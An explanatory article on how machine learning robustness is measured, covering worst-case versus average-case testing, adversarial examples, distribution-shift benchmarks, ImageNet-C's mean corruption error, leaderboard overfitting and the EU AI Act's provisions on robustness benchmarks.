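# How Machine Learning Robustness Became a Benchmark Score: Corruption Suites, Shift Benchmarks and Leaderboards

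## What does it mean to test a model for the worst case rather than the average?

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's capacity to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from the ones its developers trained it on. An image recogniser that does well on clear photographs may fail in fog, on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, or on a picture someone has doctored to fool it. Early research on such failures was largely about worst cases. From about 2019, researchers organised much of the work around public tests that summarise a model's failures in one number, and public rankings based on it. That number is often an average, which can look good even when the model does very badly in one case.

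### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed set. For example, an email filter labels each message as spam or not spam. Developers check a classifier on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training, such as 1,000 messages that people have sorted by hand. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model labels correctly, so a filter that gets 970 of the 1,000 messages right has an accuracy of 97%.

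That figure holds only for messages like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. A spam filter trained on last year's mail faces it when fraudsters take up a new kind of scam. Medicine has more serious cases. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of training a model on patients from a few hospitals and then deploying it in others.

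An adversarial example is an input that somebody alters on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A spammer who writes "fr3e" for "free" to slip past a filter is making one. In the best-known case from research, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon. The change only has to cause a mistake and can be visible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses.

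Whether a model can withstand attack depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, which is specified in a threat model. The maker of a bicycle lock, for example, might promise five minutes of resistance to bolt cutters but promise nothing about angle grinders. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Much research on images deliberately simplifies the problem by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model but can change each pixel value by at most a small fixed amount.

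A benchmark is a fixed dataset, task and scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community adopts them as its shared means of comparison. The metric summarises successes and failures on individual inputs as "a single number or score". A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by that score.

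### Three meanings of "worst case"

Robustness researchers have used the phrase for three different things, and a good test for one may be useless for another.

The worst case can mean the most damaging change that a threat model allows to a single input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term this way when it describes adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Testing for the worst case takes a search, because random changes almost never come close to it. The paper's explanation of adversarial examples starts from a simple linear model, which multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, the total shifts by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a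 weight. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size their typical effect is only *εm*√*n*. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the deliberate change therefore has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

Measurements on real networks show the same gap. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested an ordinarily trained classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 94.38% on the unaltered images. When they randomly changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the classifier's accuracy was 91.31%, averaged over 100 random changes per image. When they instead used an algorithm to search for a harmful change to each image within the same limit, accuracy fell to 1.25%.

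If a search finds no harmful change, there may be none to find, or the search may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them. They insist on attacks designed against the defence under test, since a defence can defeat a standard attack without removing the errors that attack was meant to find.

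In a second meaning, the worst case is the group or condition, among those defined in advance, on which the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. The smallest of the four resulting groups, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard network reached 97.3% test accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a network trained to tell blond hair from dark reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. Training accuracy did not reveal these gaps, since both networks had labelled at least 99.9% of even their worst group's training images correctly.

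A test of this kind requires a list of groups, a group label on every test example, and enough examples in each group to measure accuracy, but no clever search. Making the list is difficult because someone has to suspect in advance what might go wrong. Sagawa and colleagues chose bird backgrounds because they already expected image classifiers to rely on them.

The last meaning of "worst case" is a failure that nobody listed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with stop signs. A self-driving car has to obey signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and ignore a stop sign on a shirt, the side of a bus or an open gate, or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Each situation is rare, but there are a great many of them. The paper also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market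 movements and to one another, and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes.

Ordinary sampling is very unlikely to find failures this rare. If a system fails once in a billion uses, Carlini and colleagues calculate, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

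One remedy is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query triggers the unwanted behaviour, which is informative even when no failure occurs. On a suitable scale, the highest of these probabilities fall roughly on a straight line, and extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the rarest inputs follow the same trend as the less rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. They measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for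 all eleven language models they tried.

The other remedy is to invent strange cases and test models on them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this, using simulated events and extreme shifts that would be hard even for people. It surely helps, but once someone writes a strange case into a test, it becomes a listed condition, and the tests still don't cover the failures nobody has listed.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an adversarial search could also cover the unlisted failures. They reason that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and cannot, that is strong evidence that chance will not do it either. The argument is sound only within the threat model, the set of changes the adversary may make, and for images that set is usually narrow. For example, a search confined to small changes to the pixels of a roadside stop sign will never reach a stop sign printed on a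 shirt.

### Averages, minimums and a mixture of the two

Let *C* be a set of conditions, such as kinds of weather or groups of patients, and let acc<sub>*c*</sub>(*f*) be the accuracy of classifier *f* under condition *c*. The two aims are then

$$\text{average case: } \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathrm{acc}_c(f)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \; \min_{c \in C}\, \mathrm{acc}_c(f)$$

The expectation on the left is the average accuracy, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. The minimum on the right is the accuracy under the single worst condition. Computing the average requires knowing how common conditions such as fog are, while the minimum requires only deciding which conditions to include. As long as accuracy within each condition stays the same, the minimum is also a lower bound on expected accuracy for any future mix of the listed conditions, because a weighted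 average can never fall below its smallest value.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the image benchmark ImageNet-C. It defines robustness to everyday image damage as an expectation over kinds of damage, in contrast to adversarial robustness, which it defines as a minimum over small changes *δ*.

The usual adversarial score is a hybrid, however. Robust accuracy, in the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give, is the fraction of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Writing Δ for the set of allowed changes, and **1** for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, this is

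$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]\Big]$$

In the definition of robust accuracy, the minimum is inside the expectation, so we take the worst change for each input *x* with its correct label *y*, then average over inputs. Suppose a test has two photographs and the attacker has two possible changes, one that makes the model misclassify only the first photograph and one that makes it misclassify only the second. If the attacker must apply the same change to both, accuracy falls to 50%. It falls to 0% if the attacker can choose a different change for each photograph, as the definition allows. Real attacks may not find the worst change, so the accuracy researchers measure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

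The outer average can hide a complete failure on one class. One classifier could have a robust accuracy of 70% on nine of ten equal-sized classes and zero on the tenth, while another could have 63% on every class. Both would get 63% overall on robust accuracy, the field's standard worst-case score.

Robey and colleagues think the inner minimum is the wrong target because it is too conservative. Training against the worst change lowers ordinary accuracy (from 94.38% to 84.38% with one standard method on CIFAR-10) to guard against a very small fraction of possible changes. They propose counting an image as safe if the model classifies it correctly under, say, 99% of random changes. Their method raised that measure from 79.17% to 88.55% while keeping ordinary accuracy at 93.82%, but the same model scored 0.71% under deliberate attack.

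Whether to test for the average or the worst case depends on who or what picks the change to the input. If the change is camera noise, handling 99% of cases correctly may be enough, and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many applications only need the risk to stay below some tolerable level. If a person with a motive picks the change, they will look for the remaining 1%. For the most severe harms, Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, since a claim of safety has to rule those out. Across the 229 models in *PRBench*, training against the worst change usually improved results under random changes too, but training for random changes did not do the same for the worst case.

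### Two models

Suppose a carmaker is choosing between two programs that read road signs and has measured each program's error rate in four conditions.

| | Clear day | Rain | Fog | Night | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

B ranks first on a leaderboard that uses the average, with 9% against A's 10%, but A ranks first if the leaderboard uses the worst condition, with 10% against B's 30%.

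Either ranking can be right, depending on how much of the driving happens at night. The average in the table weights the four conditions equally, but few people drive in those proportions. If *w* is the share of driving that happens at night, B's overall error is 2% + 28% × *w*, which exceeds A's 10% once *w* is above about 29%. For someone who drives at night 1% of the time, B errs on about 2.3% of signs and is much better than A, unless mistakes at night are far more harmful. If a thief or saboteur can wait for dark, *w* is 1 and B errs on 30% of signs.

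The worst-case error is also harder to measure than the average. With 250 test photographs per condition, chance would move B's night-time error by about three percentage points from one test to another, but its average by less than one. Both figures also depend on which conditions are tested. If the carmaker had not thought to test at night, B's average and worst-case errors would both have been 2%, and it would have topped both leaderboards.

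Anyone who wants to rank models by robustness has to choose which conditions to test, how much each one counts, and how hard to search within them for failures. Once a research community agrees on these choices, its members can compare methods on equal terms and expose claims that do not hold up. But they can also spend years improving a score that no longer measures the worst-case failure that first worried them.

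## Why did researchers want robustness turned into benchmarks?

When work on robustness benchmarks began, machine learning researchers had been measuring progress by scores on shared tests for about thirty years. This had worked well for speech and image recognition, and researchers who worried about how models fail hoped it would work for robustness too.

### The common-task tradition

The habit of turning research problems into benchmarks began in speech recognition and machine translation, after critics had accused researchers of falling for glamorous theories instead of checking what worked. Raji and colleagues trace the response to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who promoted the Common Task Framework from the mid-1980s. Participants received the same public training data with the correct answers and tried to learn the same prediction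 rule from it, and a referee scored their entries. Researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now run a test every hour. Breakthroughs were still rare, but everyone could see small gains add up.

A shared test could also steer research towards a topic. The US government spent more than $6.5 million on its FERET programme between 1993 and 1998 to draw researchers to face recognition, a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. Before FERET released a common database of faces, few developers had tested their face recognition algorithms on the same pictures, so nobody could say which was best.

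Later benchmark builders had in mind the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. It had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many pictures as the popular image tests of its day, and its makers ran an annual competition on it from 2010 to 2017. The 2012 win by a neural network named AlexNet led much of the field to take up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The equivalent for language was GLUE (2018), which combined several existing tests of English comprehension into one score with a public leaderboard. Google first demonstrated the strength of its language model BERT on GLUE.

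Researchers like benchmarks because they make new methods easier to test and publish. Suppose a doctoral student has an idea for making image classifiers cope with fog. Without a benchmark, she has to collect and label foggy photographs, get her rivals' methods running, and persuade reviewers that her photographs were a fair choice. With one, she can download the test, run her own method and compare its score with those already published. If she is half a point ahead, she can publish the result, and everyone else who works on the same test has a reason to read it.

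Reviewers also push researchers to use established benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe the standard complaint that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset". They found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models had used GLUE.

### The argument for measuring safety

Dan Hendrycks, who co-created ImageNet-C, has argued for years that safety research should use benchmarks. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

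In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks wrote that the open problems need thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine learning community should work on them. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, he and his colleagues argue for starting soon, citing a report for the Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They don't expect market pressure to get this work done. Their example is the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in haste to keep up with a competitor, and which crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people.

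The next premise is that machine learning researchers work on what they can measure. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks drafted with Thomas Woodside in 2022, opens with the line "Metrics drive the ML field." They argue that anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield therefore has to define its metrics. ImageNet and GLUE support this, but both are benchmarks that succeeded. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that a single defect, such as awkward software, can leave a benchmark with no users, and that the most used benchmarks tend to attract still more use. Adversarial examples are a partial counterexample, since they drew a great deal of research before the field had an agreed leaderboard, although nearly every paper reported some measure of accuracy under attack.

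The third premise is that researchers can reduce a vague worry to a "microcosm", a small problem that resembles the large one and is simple enough to score. This is often possible. For example, "cope with unexpected conditions" is too vague for a student to work on for a year, but researchers can narrow it to "reduce errors on these foggy photographs".

Finally, progress on the small problem has to carry over to the large one. This premise is the most open to doubt, as Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. The Center for AI Safety post says that researchers can exploit a benchmark's peculiarities, and that solving a benchmark does not mean solving the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against concentrating on any one simplification, in particular the assumption that attackers may change each image only very slightly. A malware author has no reason to make a program look almost identical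 to a harmless one, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

If all four premises hold, a good benchmark is more useful than another defence or training method, because it leads people to develop those. Researchers took this approach with ImageNet-C for everyday image damage, with WILDS for shifts that occur in real use, and with RobustBench for attacks, where many published defences had failed under closer testing.

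However, the advice on making a benchmark popular is hard to reconcile with the worst-case aim. The Center for AI Safety post calls it "a very bad idea" to resist averaging a benchmark's subcategories, because researchers are much more likely to use a test that gives a single number. The lowest subcategory score is also a single number and just as easy to remember. A stronger reason to use the average is the post's advice that a benchmark should be able to detect an improvement of 1%, since chance moves a worst-case score more than an average. A test with ten equally large conditions would need about ten times as much data to measure the worst one as precisely as the average.

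The post also gives designers useful advice to drop whatever current models already do well and keep what they do worst on. It recommends including many real sources of variation and warns that a random number generator adds only one. For example, a thousand random densities of the same artificial fog still add only one kind of fog to a benchmark.

### What the critics found

Raji and colleagues criticize benchmarks that lack construct validity, meaning that the tests do not represent what they are claimed to measure. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", yet 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's makers promised a test of general language understanding, but they picked its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and filtered them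 largely for practical reasons such as licensing.

The objection also applies to "robustness", which is at least as broad a word as "vision". Good results on noise, blur and fog support a claim only about those corruptions. Averaging the results also treats a point gained on one corruption as equal to a point gained on another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who explains that this can be meaningless because 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, while sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones needs perhaps 99% or more.

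They would keep benchmarks for narrow, concrete tasks and add other methods, including audits, adversarial testing and separate results for each subgroup. For robustness research, that would partly mean returning to the methods it started with.

A score can also be misleading about performance on the test itself. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues drew on 107 papers that had found fault with evaluations in different parts of machine learning. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had duplicates in the training set, and models' performance fell by as much as 14% once researchers removed them. In adversarial robustness, newer training methods were no better than a standard one that stopped training early. They had seemed better because researchers had compared them with a poorly tuned older method.

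Liao and colleagues count these as failures of internal validity, meaning the comparison is wrong even on its own benchmark. Such failures are mostly a reason to build better benchmarks, with clean data, shared code and strong baselines. In a failure of external validity, the result is correct but does not carry over to other data or to real use. Careful testing on a single benchmark will not reveal this kind of failure, which matters most to someone who wants a model to work in conditions nobody tested.

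The choice of tasks can also decide which model wins. SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, averages the results of eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models again on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, and six different models came first in at least one of these rankings. The people who built the benchmark had thought all eight tasks reasonable, so a method's reputation could depend on a fairly arbitrary choice. Designers of robustness benchmarks make the same kind of choice when they decide which corruptions to include, such as snow.

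Dehghani and colleagues also object to averaging scores, because it penalises a model that is brilliant at one task and poor at another, which may be unfair to a promising specialist. Someone worried about worst cases would object for nearly the opposite reason. In robustness that penalty is desirable, and averaging makes it too mild.

The same paper has some of the best evidence for fixed benchmarks, even imperfect ones, because it also looks at fields that lack them. Researchers in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have had much more freedom to choose tests that suit their methods. According to Liao and colleagues, most of that field's claimed advances over several years failed to beat established older methods when others checked.

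### Goodhart's law on a public test set

The best-known objection to targets is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen to a public benchmark even if nobody cheats.

Suppose 100 research groups each try a new training method, none of the methods has any effect, and every model has a true accuracy of 90%. On a test of 10,000 images, chance typically moves a score by about 0.3 percentage points. If these shifts are independent, the best of the 100 models will score about 90.75%, and its group is the most likely to publish. The leaderboard then shows a gain of about 0.75 points that would disappear on new images. In reality the effect would be smaller, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so chance tends to move their scores in the same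 direction.

The false gain from reusing a test set can grow if later entries use earlier scores. Suppose someone submits 1,000 answer sheets, all filled in by tossing a coin, to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Some sheets will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. If that person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then lets all 1,000 sheets vote on each question, the resulting sheet will get about 60% right, though it would do no better than a coin on new questions. Dehghani and colleagues give the general rule that the false gain from *i* scored entries on a test of *N* examples can grow in proportion to √(*i*/*N*). They compare getting extra access to the test set with buying more lottery tickets.

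The popular benchmarks have held up despite this. Liao and colleagues report that even a decade of reuse produced little or no overfitting (scores inflated by fitting the particular test examples) on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and more than 100 Kaggle classification competitions. One reason may be that tests with many classes are much harder to overfit than yes-or-no questions.

Much of this reassurance comes from researchers who collected a new test set in the same way as the old one and found that the gains held up. Dehghani and colleagues pass on the objection that it may be impossible to collect a second set for rare or one-off events. More importantly, a new set collected in the same way can show that a method's gains were luck, but not that they depend on something the old and new sets have in common.

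Imagine a benchmark that tests for fog by laying a computer-generated grey haze over photographs. Some methods help a model see through fog in general, while others help only with this particular haze, and the leaderboard rewards both alike. Fresh photographs under the same haze would confirm every gain. Let a method's total gain in score be *s* = *g* + *t*, where *g* is the part that would carry over to real fog and *t* is the part specific to the test. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero across all the methods that people try, then a method with a gain of *s* has on average a real gain of

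$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_t^2}\; s$$

where *σ<sub>g</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>* are the standard deviations of the two parts, a measure of how much they vary from method to method. When they vary equally, half of the winner's gain is real. When the test-specific part varies twice as much, only a fifth is. Researchers can make the ratio worse without meaning to, because once the haze is public, the quickest way up the table may be to train on something very like it.

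So a benchmark can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. In this example, the winner is better in fog, but by less than its score suggests. The size of that gap depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions people care about, and researchers can only find it out by trying the winning methods on a different test.

### Benchmarks in European law

A misleading score in a research paper mostly wastes other researchers' time. The consequences are more serious if regulators rely on it, and the European Union has written benchmarks into its 2024 AI Act.

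Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used as safety components of certain products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. To address how accuracy and robustness should be measured, the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". This duty is mild, since it does not name a benchmark, set a pass mark or oblige companies to use a particular test. Companies must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare a robustness figure.

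The article also divides the subject differently from most researchers. It puts errors and faults under robustness, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible", and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Its clause on benchmarks mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines these provisions to bring the legal terms and the research closer together. The mismatch matters in practice because a model can do well on random noise and fail almost completely under attack.

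In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies for the Commission's own Joint Research Centre and gave nine reasons for caution about benchmarks. They note that benchmarks will also help decide which general-purpose models the Act treats as posing systemic risks. One of their examples is a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately, but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. It would therefore have been least useful for patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

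The review also casts doubt on the promise of easy replication. One of its sources examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. The review points out that benchmarks usually reveal little about how a model fails, which a regulator needs to know. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends borrowing from established risk management and mapping what a benchmark can and cannot measure.

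There is still time to act on this advice, because an amending law passed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one annex of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Once the EU has officially published the standards, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The Act leaves others to decide what an "appropriate level" of robustness is, including whether a good average can make up for a condition in which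 the system fails badly.

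## How does a corruption suite turn robustness into one number?

A corruption suite is a test set made by applying artificial damage, such as noise, blur or fog, to ordinary images or other inputs. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released the best-known one, ImageNet-C, in 2019, along with a formula, the mean corruption error (mCE), that condenses a classifier's results in 75 conditions into one number. Other researchers have since built similar suites for many kinds of model, including vision-language models and agents.

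### Seventy-five ways to damage a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich took ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which show objects from 1,000 classes, and wrote programs that damage them in 15 ways. They grouped these into noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Most imitate a familiar fault. Gaussian noise resembles the grain in photographs from dark rooms, zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and pixelation when someone enlarges a small image.

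Each corruption type comes in five severities, from barely visible to overwhelming, which makes 75 test conditions. The programs add some randomness, so the fog differs from image to image even though the same algorithm generates it. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the corrupted images as files so that everyone could test on exactly the same ones. They also made smaller versions, such as CIFAR-10-C, for quick experiments.

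The test is meant to measure how well a network copes with corruptions it was not trained on. People have no trouble with a new Instagram filter, but earlier studies had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other blurs. A network trained on ImageNet-C's own fog would therefore get a score that overstated its robustness. The 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, banned training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to say whether they have done it. Researchers can tune a method before the final test on four extra corruptions, such as a spatter of rain or mud on the lens.

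Researchers may still train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, which the 2019 paper gives as an example, and this leaves a sizeable loophole. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained a separate network on each corruption and checked whether it also did better on the others. Training on any one of ImageNet-C's three noises made a network much more robust to the other two. Uniform noise probably helps with all three, so a researcher can follow the rule and still train for a fifth of the test.

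### The calculation

Let *E<sub>s,c</sub>* be the share of images that a classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error (CE) adds up the classifier's error rates over the five severities and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

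Researchers multiply the results by 100, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100. Lower scores are better, and a score can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 104.4. People often write mCE with a percent sign, but it is not a percentage of images.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many researchers use as a baseline, has an mCE of 76.7. The AlexNet errors and CE values in the table below come from the paper. Multiplying them gives ResNet-50's error rates, which are approximate because the paper rounds the CE values.

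| Family | Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| | Shot | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |
| | Impulse | 92.3% | 83 | 77% |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0% | 75 | 62% |
| | Glass | 82.6% | 89 | 74% |
| | Motion | 78.6% | 78 | 61% |
| | Zoom | 79.8% | 80 | 64% |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% |
| | Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% |
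| | Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| | Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| | Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 85 | 55% |
| | Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 55% |
| | JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |
| **Average** | | 78.9% | 76.7 | 61% |

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of undamaged images and about 61% of damaged ones. Its score of 76.7 means that the network makes, on average, about three-quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet on damaged images, so it doesn't show either error rate. The score averages results that range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur.

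### What the weights do

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, usually obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. The division also changes how much each mistake counts. If a network's error on brightness falls by one percentage point, its mCE falls by 0.118, but the same improvement on impulse noise lowers it by only 0.072. A mistake on a brightened image therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one on an image with impulse noise, only because AlexNet made fewer mistakes on brightened images.

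Dividing by AlexNet's error can also change which corruption looks worst. ResNet-50 makes the most mistakes on impulse noise, but its highest CE is for glass blur, where it has improved least on AlexNet. Elastic distortion has the next highest CE, even though the network makes more mistakes under at least ten other corruptions. The raw error rates are more useful for finding out where a network is likely to fail.

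The choice of baseline can affect which network wins. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary network that is always wrong, and any baseline does put the corruptions on a common scale. But suppose network A's error is 10 percentage points lower than network B's on impulse noise, B's is 8 points lower on brightness, and they are otherwise equal. B has the better mCE even though A makes fewer mistakes on average.

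The name mCE now also refers to more than one calculation. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses it for a score with the always-wrong baseline, averaged over 19 corruptions instead of 15. On the original 15, that baseline would give ResNet-50 a score of about 61. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting the plain average error beside the mCE, and notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the test. The leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of the project's own page, includes a warning that the developers of one entry had an ordinary ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, not 76.7, so their method had lowered the mCE by more than the ranking suggested.

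After the division, all 15 corruptions count equally, so even a complete failure on one of them has a limited effect on the score. If ResNet-50 misclassified every foggy image, its CE for fog would rise from 66 to 122, but its mCE would rise only from 76.7 to 80.4, still the best of the seven networks in the paper's main table. In a milder, real case, VGG-19 is slightly worse than AlexNet on pixelated images, but its mCE of 88.9 is comfortably better than AlexNet's.

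Equal weights also favour whichever kind of damage has the most entries. Eight of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noises, blurs or pixelation, and Laugros and colleagues found that these eight overlap heavily. They then compared four methods with good ImageNet-C scores. ANT, which trains networks on especially difficult noise, lowered the average CE by 21 points on those eight corruptions and by only 5 on the other seven. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered images, lowered it by 15 and 8. The standard network had a little more room to improve on the first group, with an average CE of 81 against 73, but that difference is far too small to explain ANT's result. Laugros and colleagues point out that resisting several kinds of blur is not obviously more important than coping with changes in light.

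### From "common" to "average"

Hendrycks and Dietterich state in their abstract that the benchmark measures performance on common corruptions, "not worst-case adversarial perturbations". They complained that many researchers used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, and they defined corruption robustness separately, as average accuracy across types of corruption rather than accuracy under the most harmful small change.

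They made this choice partly because classifiers in use often receive poor images, even when no one is attacking them, and this matters most in systems where mistakes are dangerous. A fixed public test would also prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

The paper's experiments support the worry about cherry-picking. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on images before ResNet-50 classified them. The mCE got worse, rising from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Someone who tested the method only on noisy images could easily have reported a success.

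They also appealed to speech recognition, where researchers had long paid more attention to street noise and background chatter than to audio designed to fool a system. Aurora-2, a test from 2000, adds noise from places such as cars, restaurants and train stations to recordings of people reading out digits. *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025) still uses it. A later Aurora test, described in Hirsch's *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (2001), came even closer to ImageNet-C's design. It used recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and added six noises that a mobile phone might pick up. The organisers averaged the share of words each system got wrong over 14 test sets, and the goal was to beat a fixed older system by 25%. Parihar and Picone's *Analysis of the Aurora Large Vocabulary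 Evaluations* reports that both entrants managed this, with average errors of 37.5% and 34.5% against the older system's 50.3%.

Their results also support the rule against training on the test's corruptions. The winning entry was significantly better than its rival on all 14 test sets when the speech recogniser had trained only on clean recordings, but on only two when the recogniser had also trained on the test's noises.

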